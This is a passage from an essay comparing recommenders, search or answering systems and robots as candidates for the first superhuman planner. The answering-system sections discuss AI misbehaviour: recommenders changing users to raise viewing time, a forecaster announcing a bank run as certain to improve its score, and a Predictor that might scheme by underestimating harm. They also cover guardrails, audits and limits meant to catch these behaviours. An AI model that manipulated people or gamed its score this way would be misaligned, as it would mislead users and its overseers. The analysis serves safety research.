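Suppose a hypothetical company has $100 billion in advertising revenue and spends $100 million a year on training. A hundredfold increase in training spending would raise the bill to $10 billion and bring in about $18 billion more, so it would be profitable. A second hundredfold increase would raise the bill to $1 trillion and bring in only about another $21 billion. On these assumptions, the company would have good reason to build a much larger recommender, but it would stop scaling up long before its revenue had grown 30 times.

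The example covers only the cost of training. A company trains a model once and spreads that cost over every request, but it pays to run the model each time someone opens the app. If a request brings in half a cent and costs a hundredth of a cent to serve, a model that is 100 times more expensive to run would cost a cent per request and lose money. Meta avoids much of this problem by serving users with smaller models that learn from GEM. The cost of serving therefore limits the size of those models more than the size of the largest model the company can train. It still reduces the return on the largest model, because some of the improvement is lost when the smaller models learn from it.

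These estimates also assume that revenue rises smoothly. Shimi thought that if YouTube's revenue depended on what people bought, extra spending on the model might achieve little for a long time and then bring a large improvement. He thought revenue from advert views could rise more steadily, because more interesting recommendations keep people watching. The commenter answered that advertisers will pay much more only if people buy much more. A recommender that learned to plan over months might produce that kind of large improvement, but a company would have to spend heavily before it knew whether this would happen.

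### Other developers are aiming at AGI

The same commenter thought a similarly large problem was that YouTube isn't trying to build AGI. YouTube might get there eventually, but another rich company that was trying would probably get there long before. Shimi agreed, and added that YouTube has less reason to do private research on AGI than a company that wants to build it. The reply to Hoang about training data argues that a team that wants to increase viewing will be satisfied with surface patterns and will stop adding resources when the gains level off.

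This is a better reason than cost to doubt that a recommender will be first. It holds even if recommenders keep improving, and it fits events so far well. Even within Google, the team building language models produced the general model, and YouTube then adapted it. For a recommender to be first, training it to predict views would have to improve its planning faster than training aimed at planning improves other systems.

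### New plans or old habits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that recommenders don't act deliberately or make plans in situations they haven't met before, and that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend) is mainly a problem for systems that do. Vendrov disagreed in the comments on the 2019 post. He wrote that a small but growing share of recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. He added that they met new situations all the time, unlike systems in the toy environments that alignment researchers usually study.

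Shah asked how Vendrov knew. In most cases Shah knew of, a system trained by reinforcement learning seemed to repeat what had worked before. He thought the only possible exceptions were the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games.

Both could be partly right. Suppose some viewers in YouTube's logs went from a beginner's chess video to one about openings, and others went from the openings video to a long tournament series, but nobody watched all three. A system like SlateQ could learn to value the openings video because it leads to the series, and then to value the beginner's video because it leads to the openings video. The system might therefore guide a viewer along a route that nobody has taken, although other viewers have taken each step.

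A recommender would provide much stronger evidence of planning if it promoted videos on how to found a chess club because club members would watch more chess a year later, and no log contained an example of this. Nobody has reported anything like it.

The available evidence concerns much shorter horizons. In YouTube's live test of SlateQ, counting later visits increased engagement. An answer to the forum question *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* cites a paper in which Facebook tried out deep reinforcement learning on its notifications. Facebook used a method that counts later rewards instead of a "bandit", a simpler method that learns from immediate rewards. The answer's writer thought this suggested some short-term planning, but couldn't tell from Facebook's paper whether a bandit would have done just as well. On present evidence, Shah's description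 fits recommenders better, at least for plans longer than a few visits.

### Recommenders as practice for aligning AGI

Vendrov and Nixon argued that working on recommender alignment is worthwhile even if recommenders never become AGI, because the two alignment problems have parts in common and researchers can learn faster from systems that billions of people already use. For example, search engines and social networks are under constant attack from intelligence agencies that want to influence elections and from companies that want a higher ranking. No company could afford to hire testers that powerful. Recommenders also receive huge amounts of human feedback of mixed quality. Both recommenders and AGI will need ways to ask people what they want and to explain their own choices.

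Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. They combined this with an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. Multiplying the two gives a risk reduction of 0.01–0.1%. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. He and Nixon could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%, and they saw about a 30% chance that their economic assumptions were wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

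Vendrov and Nixon also described how success could do harm. If people came to see their recommenders as caring and dependable, they might lose their scepticism and let AI make more important decisions. The methods that worked on recommenders might then fail on more capable systems, which would increase the overall risk. Vendrov and Nixon also saw a danger of misuse, since a recommender that can reduce anger can also increase it. A partly aligned one might suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

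Shah answered that people who want to align AGI should do whatever helps most with that, and he didn't expect it to be work on recommenders. His answer has become more persuasive since 2019. Assistants built on language models now have very large numbers of users who give feedback in plain words, so researchers no longer need recommenders to practise at scale.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

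Vendrov and Nixon opened their post by blaming recommenders for damaged relationships, weaker thinking and political radicalisation. Shah checked the four links they gave as evidence. Two were news articles, which he disregarded. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones reducing people's mental capacity, which might have as much to do with email as with recommenders. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem.

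Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific problems was "quite weak and speculative" and said that he should have made his uncertainty clearer. The post has carried a note saying so since October 2021. He didn't think the concession affected his main argument, which was about AGI, but it does affect the post's estimate that one million years of healthy life are lost every year. That estimate relies on a guess that better recommendations would improve the time people spend with recommenders by 1%. Vendrov and Nixon put that time at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years a year.

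Research on YouTube and radicalisation was divided at the time. A 2021 forum post, *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you*, summarises a video in which Jordan Harrod, who makes videos about AI, reviewed several studies. Some found that the algorithm contributed to radicalisation and others that it didn't, and Harrod thought they all had the same weaknesses. The more recent field experiments on X are better evidence that the order of a feed can shift attitudes, but they don't settle whether recommenders do more harm than good.

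Shah argued that without a clearly identified problem, nobody can be confident that a change to a recommender will help rather than hurt. Vendrov replied that some changes would be good in almost any case, such as training recommenders on what users think, after reflection, of what they watched.

### Tournesol

Tournesol, a non-profit project that Hoang and colleagues launched, collects judgements of that kind from outside YouTube. Contributors compare YouTube videos and say which is better on criteria such as scientific accuracy and entertainment value. According to Hoang, they can also rate their confidence from zero to three stars. Students and researchers can sign in with an institutional email address, which makes it harder for someone to flood the database with fake accounts.

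Comparisons are useful because people find it easier to say which of two videos is more accurate than to give each a mark out of 100. Statisticians often turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer video A to video B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Here s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the two videos' scores. If 75% of people prefer A to B, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. If 75% also prefer B to C, the model predicts that 90% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two. A modest number of comparisons can therefore rank many videos.

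The number of videos is still a serious difficulty. A thousand contributors who each watched for eight hours a day would see about 1% of what users upload daily, so a trained model would have to estimate their judgements of the rest. According to Shah, a model trained on too few examples may give high scores to harmful videos unlike any it has seen. Shah also noted that it may serve users badly if they differ from the people who supplied the judgements, for instance by hiding "mindless fun" from those who want it.

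Tournesol also has no control over what YouTube optimises. Shimi thought the project was worth supporting even if YouTube's algorithm never became dangerous, because researchers could use Tournesol's database to test methods for teaching human values to AI.

### What would come first if a recommender led

If a recommender were ahead, the most urgent task would be to teach it users' considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with more information and time to think. A capable planner trying to increase viewing time could do so by changing its users, and better predictions would only make it more effective. Vendrov and Nixon suggest letting people describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends. They also suggest giving people a monthly summary of how they spent their time, with a simple way to say how they would like to spend it.

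A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender explained why this is difficult. Few users give ratings or adjust settings, and people who say they want uplifting documentaries often watch crime shows. If Netflix began following stated preferences and more people cancelled, it would be unclear whether they really preferred what they had said they wanted or what they had been watching. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people weeks later whether they were glad they had watched a show.

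Outside audits would be almost as urgent, because only the company can see what its recommender predicts and what it earns by acting on them. Auditors would need the logs, permission to run randomised experiments and access to the largest model, since they could miss planning that had developed there if they examined only the small models it trains to serve users. They could also test new versions on simulated users before release, as Carroll and colleagues proposed. Vendrov wanted companies to open their systems to researchers in any case. Shah worried that the first embarrassing discovery would force a company to scrap its recommender, which is a reason to agree beforehand on what auditors will publish and when.

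Limits on optimising for engagement would be the quickest measure to introduce. The reply to Hoang about training data suggested that engineers worried about planning could simply reward a recommender only for immediate results. Its writer suspected that companies had avoided this because it would cost them money. The limit would also have to cover how a company chooses between versions of its recommender, because Krueger and colleagues showed in simulation that selecting the most successful learners can reintroduce long-term effects.

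A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can't help someone train for a marathon or work through a statistics course, though many users might want that help on reflection. A sensible compromise would be to let a recommender plan further ahead only after outside auditors had checked what it was planning for.

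## Search engines and systems that answer without acting

A search engine starts with a user's question, whereas a recommender has to infer what the user wants. For about two decades, Google answered mainly with a ranked list of web pages. It kept an index of the web, found the pages that matched the query, and ordered them by estimated relevance and quality, based partly on how many other pages linked to them. The user then read the pages and worked out the answer. This kind of system has to predict which page will satisfy the user, but it needs little knowledge of the page's subject.

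### From ranking pages to writing answers

In 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, short summaries written by a language model, above the links in its search results. They had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to the EconoTimes article *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. The article cites a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, though the study didn't establish that the summaries caused this.

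Google's AI Mode replaces the list of results with a conversation. It launched for some paying subscribers in March 2025 and for everyone in the US that May. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model splits a question into many related searches and writes one answer with links. If a family asks which of two towns has a Spanish-language school and a fast train to the city, the system could look up schools, timetables and rents separately, combine the results, and then take a follow-up question about parks. Queries in AI Mode are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising.

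Google's next step was to have Search carry out tasks. In May 2026 it announced agents that keep running in the background after the user has left, along with its first new search box in more than 25 years. By then AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, PPC Land reported. Google first released the agents in June, to subscribers on one of its paid plans (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers*). More agents are due in Search, followed by ways to make money from them, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) concludes that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming one product.

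Search is therefore no longer worth treating as a separate candidate. It still contributes fresh documents and a record of what billions of people want to know, but Gemini does the reasoning, as it now does part of the work of YouTube's recommender. If Google Search became the first system to model the world and plan better than people, it would be because a language-model agent could already do so. An older idea remains separate, that a system could become superhuman at modelling the world while people made all the decisions.

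### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for systems that answer without acting in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a charity that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make sure those goals were good. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer design, and his example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't pursuing a goal.

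Karnofsky described a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the existing data. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose to write the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows. Nearly all software allowed this, so Karnofsky thought tools should be the "default picture" of how AGI would work. This kind of tool still plans, since it compares the consequences of actions, unlike a pure predictor such as the hurricane model.

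Karnofsky also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data would not have to collect it, because it could recommend what to collect and explain why. Teams racing for power might build agents anyway, but he thought this called for security measures to stop them. People that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of good goals even if they had one.

### The pressure to act

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why tools would lose out to agents, one of them economic. If a person's checking takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine improves, people also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where human players worked with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, some as trivial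 as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

Branwen's other reason is that acting helps a system learn by letting it choose what to find out. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a wax's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, it can find the answer to within one degree in seven tests. If it tested random temperatures, it would need on the order of a hundred. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

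Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument is also about performance, whereas Karnofsky preferred tools for their safety. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, that plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, since it is the most capable resource available.

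Branwen was right about what companies would build. Karnofsky's examples of tools included Google Search, and Google is now adding agents to it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the change to business sense, because users want AIs that act.

The evidence on how systems learn is more mixed. Language models got most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting, and reinforcement learning came afterwards. Weather models trained only on recorded data became superhuman at some forecasts. Learning by prediction has achieved more than Branwen's argument suggests, though the strongest systems for long tasks also train by acting.

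Karnofsky was partly right that calculation could be separated from action. The same language model can answer a question or book a flight, depending on the software around it. But that software is easy to write, so the separation offers little protection. A language model's advice is also harder to check than a mapping app's, because the model doesn't reliably list its options and their scores.

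### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a more radical version of the tool, called "Scientist AI." *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system with two parts. A world model proposes causal explanations of the data and assigns them probabilities, and an inference machine uses these explanations to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system has no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation.

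Suppose an office fridge is warm. At first there is a 20% chance that the motor has failed and an 80% chance that someone left the door open. Someone shuts the door, but the fridge is still warm the next morning. That would happen 90% of the time with a failed motor and 10% of the time otherwise, so the probability of a failed motor rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. Will milk left in the fridge tonight go sour? If the chance is 80% with a failed motor and 5% without, the answer is 0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 57%. In general,

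$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, h),$$

where y is a possible answer, x is the question, D is the data and h runs over the explanations. The system keeps every explanation in play, so it can warn about a danger that follows only from an unlikely one.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A neural network called the Predictor quickly estimates probabilities. For harder questions, an Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. Users can read these statements as well as the final probability.

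Before training, another component labels the data by source. If a contractor writes that a bridge is safe, the system records that the contractor wrote this, not that the bridge is safe. The Explainer must then treat "the bridge is safe" as one possible reason for the contractor's words, alongside others, such as wanting to be paid. People can later ask whether the bridge is safe rather than what a contractor would say. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the Predictor from imitating the people in its data, including their lies and their wish to survive.

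The Predictor also trains on a fixed set of data, and developers may not judge it by anything that happens after it gives an answer. They may not even choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

A guardrail then checks each answer or proposed action before release, using the Predictor to estimate how much it would raise the probability of specified harms. Suppose the chance of a harm is 1% if the system gives no answer and 2% if it answers. Answering roughly doubles the odds, and if that increase exceeds a chosen limit, the system withholds the answer.

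Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing a specified harm, even behind the guardrail, is above a chosen safety limit:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

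Those figures are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Probably few random networks could carry out a complicated harmful plan, but C<sub>bad</sub> is less certain, since reasoning towards goals might be an efficient way to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scheming Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which would make it less accurate and which training does not reward. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations.

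Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a large neural network, because no simple theory describes what it does. He would build the world model from conventional software, and he argues that it must cover people as well as physics, since many of the harms an AI can do are social. Modelling people in conventional software is hard, because nobody has described processes such as the spread of a rumour through a town in anything like the detail of the laws of motion.

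The 2026 paper gives requirements for the labelling step but not a finished algorithm. It contains a proof but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well a Scientist AI would predict compared with people or today's language models. On present evidence, language-model agents are far ahead of a Scientist AI.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a system that only answers questions can change the events it predicts. Branwen points out that a map service changes the traffic if enough drivers follow the same directions. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a 2019 story about this problem, featuring an imaginary machine called the Predict-O-Matic that answers questions about the future. An intern notices that several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would somehow have to choose. A mathematician answers that training only moves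 the machine's outputs closer to what has already happened, which is different from rewarding it for results. Demski was unsure who was right and deliberately made no character entirely right.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a mathematical example. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

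$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all make themselves true. Suppose the AI earns twice the probability it gave to whatever happened, minus p² + (1 − p)². When a forecast can't affect events, this rule gives the best average score for honesty. Here it doesn't:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
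| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that optimized only for its score would announce that a bank run was certain. The forecast would be slightly wrong and would probably destroy the bank, but it would make the outcome very predictable.

Whether training produces an AI that answers without acting depends on what the training rewards. If developers train a system on past records and then stop training it, the training doesn't reward it for influencing events, because the recorded outcomes were settled before it made any prediction.

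The middle case is a system that developers retrain on the results of its own forecasts, each time treating those results as fixed. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% produces a true chance of 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and so on down to 10%. One that starts at 70% climbs to 90%. Both final forecasts are self-fulfilling, but the starting point determines which one the system reaches, and nothing in the training searches for the best score. Demski described a similar process in a comment on John_Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Someone keeps asking the machine what they will do next, then does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and together they settle into a routine without either having searched for it.

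Training is dangerous when it compares systems by how accurate their forecasts prove after publication. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple prediction task as well as with their simulated news site. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners with ordinary training did not use this effect, but many did when the researchers added an outer loop that copied the best learners.

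A better scoring rule is only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as anyone likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They also proved that no rule can keep forecasts this close to honest when there are three or more outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses. If they forecast equally well, none benefits from steering people towards an outcome that is easy to predict.

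### What would come first if answering systems led

If answering systems were ahead, truthful answers would matter most, since people would rely on them for decisions they could no longer check. Developers could test whether a system's probabilities are calibrated, as those for adverts have to be, by asking it questions whose answers become known later. They should also check what an answer leaves out, because a summary can recommend a plan without mentioning its main drawback. Training on users' approval works against truthful and complete answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them, and a pleasing answer is often easier to produce than a correct one.

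Developers should also keep the effects of answers out of training. As with recommenders, avoiding reinforcement learning is not enough, because keeping whichever released version users return to most also selects for effects on people. Developers need to measure some things after release to find faults. A reasonable rule would let them use those measurements to withdraw a bad version but not to choose the most influential one. For forecasts that could move markets or elections, developers could judge accuracy on predictions that nobody had seen before the event. Companies would lose some of the learning from action that Branwen describes.

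As soon as the system was good, it would be urgent to check what people connect to it. Anyone could write a short program that asks which action would most increase a firm's profits, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. The combination would be an agent even though the answering system hadn't changed, and Bengio and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor. Providers could require customers to register programs that act on answers automatically, and test each combination as a whole. They could also limit how much money or access a program had until it passed. The map service was safe partly because a driver could look at the route and refuse it, and a program that follows every instruction removes that protection.

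## Robots and self-driving cars

A robot senses the world through a body and acts in it directly, while a system that only answers questions leaves the acting to people or other programs. Hoang thought a body was not very relevant to AGI. Others think a system has to act in the world to learn how it works, which would give robots an advantage over systems trained on text and clicks. But there is a strong argument that robots will be among the last systems to match people, because perceiving and moving are much harder than they look.

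### The case for a body

Acting helps a system find out what causes what. Suppose one system learns to carry mugs of tea from videos of people, and another learns by carrying them with a robot's body. A full mug spills 10% of the time at a slow walk and 40% at a fast one. A nearly empty mug never spills at a slow walk and spills 2% of the time at a fast one. The people in the videos roughly know this, so they carry 90% of the full mugs slowly and 90% of the nearly empty ones fast. If half the mugs are full, the two systems see the following.

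| Walking speed | Spills in the videos | Spills when the robot tosses a coin to choose its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% | 5% |
| Fast | 6% | 21% |

In the videos, slow walkers spill more often because they are usually carrying full mugs, but the robot discovers that walking slowly prevents spills. A careful viewer could reach the same conclusion by comparing equally full mugs, if the video showed how full they were. Video rarely shows how heavy a closed box is or how tightly someone is gripping a plate, but a robot can find out by picking them up.

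Verbal instructions leave out even more. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of asking a robot to put away the groceries, which doesn't specify where the milk goes or that the owner likes the jars pushed up against one side of the fridge. A demonstration on the robot itself would be far more precise. Touch is especially hard to put into words. People who read in a manual that a screw should be snug know how that feels only if they have tightened screws before.

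Even so, the first superhuman planner may not have a body. People have written down the results of many experiments, so a system can learn from actions it never took. A language-model agent can also act and see the results, for instance by running a program and reading the error message. A body helps most with touch and force, which people have seldom recorded, and least with tasks such as planning a budget.

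### Moravec's paradox

The opposing argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to build AI that reasons formally than AI that perceives and moves as well as a person. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement are older skills than formal reasoning, so natural selection has had longer to improve them.

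Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, develops this explanation by comparing brains with AI systems on computing power, data and algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation (FLOP), the computation in the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds, is

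$$10^{14} \times (1\ \text{to}\ 100) \times 10^{9} = 10^{23}\ \text{to}\ 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The leading AI systems already use more computation than this in training, and much more data than a person takes in. Erdil reasons that they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's. So the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, though not for all, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

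The brain's advantage should be greatest in very old skills that strongly affect survival, such as seeing and moving. Language is much newer, and the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for evolution to have refined it much. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Erdil's rough test is how much people differ after the same amount of training. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, which suggests that evolution has not optimised people for mathematics. Almost everyone can cross a cluttered room, which makes the task look easier than it is.

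Erdil calls this picture speculative, and evolution can explain almost any failure of AI after the fact. But these predictions, made in December 2024, have held up well so far. Language models now do much desk work, while robots are still learning to tidy a bedroom. The argument is only about perception and movement, so it gives no reason to think that planning is especially hard for a robot, which could get its plans from a language model.

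Robot developers also use comparatively little computing power. Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation (handling objects) typically use about 1% of the training compute of leading models in other fields. In its data, NVIDIA's robot model GR00T-N1.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train in June 2025, and the language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> a month later. GR00T-N1.5's training compute was still within Erdil's range for 30 years of human life, yet a child handles unfamiliar objects far better than any robot. Computing power is therefore probably not the main obstacle, as Epoch AI also concludes. A company could afford to train a robot model a hundred times larger, but it would need enough data to make the extra computation worthwhile.

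### How robot models work

The best robots for varied household and factory tasks now use a foundation model adapted to each task. The most common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Figure, a California maker of humanoid robots, divides the work between layers that run at different speeds.

1. A slow layer interprets the camera images and the instruction, and passes on a summary of what to do.
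2. A fast layer combines the summary with the latest sensor readings and produces movements 200 times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*.
3. A bottom layer keeps the whole body stable. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that this layer trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once. The same version added cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips.

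If the instruction is to put a cup in the sink, the slow layer picks out the cup and the sink, the fast layer moves the arm and fingers, and the bottom layer stops the robot from toppling as it leans over.

Developers train vision-language-action models (VLAs) mainly by imitation. People demonstrate a task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the model learns to reproduce their movements, so any world model it has is implicit. For example, a robot trained on people who carry full mugs slowly would also carry them slowly, even if nothing in its network represented a spill.

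Demonstrations on robots are slow and expensive to collect, so developers want to use videos of people too. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats the human body as one more type of robot. It describes tracking people's hands in three dimensions and training a model to predict the hands' paths, just as it predicts the path of a robot's gripper. In one test, the robot data showed only how to place eggs in cartons, while the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Robots could learn from the human videos once their earlier training on robot data was diverse enough.

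A newer type of model generates video of what the robot's camera should see over the next moments, along with the movements that would produce that view. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, from November 2026, is one example. This approach has two advantages over a VLA. The model can learn how objects behave from any video, even without a record of the movements involved, and engineers can inspect its predictions by watching the video it generates. But a model that generates only one future and acts on it isn't planning, because it has no alternatives to compare.

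### What robots could do in early 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks. They chose the best robot of any type for each task, such as a humanoid, an arm or a drone, but excluded robots that people control remotely or that follow a script.

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |
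| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits, even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

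Robots do well where their surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A warehouse varies less than a kitchen because its owner can arrange the building around the robots. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of robots in such warehouses at over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists.

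The main obstacle they found was transfer, which means doing a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door with a key, but nobody had shown it unlocking a different lock. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) likewise calls generalisation a bigger challenge than agility. Success rates have been lower with more varied laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence's robots had a 95% success rate with T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% with harder items such as jeans.

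Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). An overall figure like this is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much results differ between tasks such as folding a towel and cooking dinner.

Robots can be useful even when they are slower than people. Most of the robots that Rivière and Denain reviewed were three to ten times slower, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind how long it takes to do the laundry while they are out.

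The two tasks with the lowest rating, furniture assembly and cooking, both need long plans, but the evidence doesn't show that robots fail at them because they plan badly. The best furniture robot could position only one type of plank, and a person drove all the screws, so the robot's ability to plan a full assembly hasn't been tested yet.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested transfer on a larger scale. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots did chores "without any new training". The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and Figure had collected no data in any of the homes. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 published the fullest account of the results, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

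| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in the right place, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Partial success received no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety or time ran out. The evaluation was blind, and no tested task made up more than 1.9% of the data used for pretraining, the broad first stage of training, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

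The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. So the trial shows that robots can transfer a known skill to a new home, which is what a household robot needs most, but not that they can work out how to do a new chore.

Most of the improvement came from pretraining on data about people. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining succeeded in about 9% of trials. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that the company uses to collect recordings of human activity because it couldn't buy enough good data. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day.

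Figure also reports a scaling law. It trained models on four amounts of human data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with every doubling. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Like the scaling laws for adverts, this one covers only the prediction of the next step. The article from 极客公园 gives no success rates in homes for the smaller amounts of data, so it is unknown how much another doubling would add to the 56%.

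The rise from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes is generalisation in the ordinary sense, so Nikolai Ensslen, a competitor who is developing humanoid robots, went too far when he said the results proved that imitation doesn't generalise. Another competitor, Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, made the better point that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. If we treat each toy as an independent step, a 40% chance of collecting about 14 toys implies a success rate of roughly 94% per toy. To tidy the whole room 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with more than 99.9% of toys.

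### Waymo

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of embodied systems that already predict and plan well among people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

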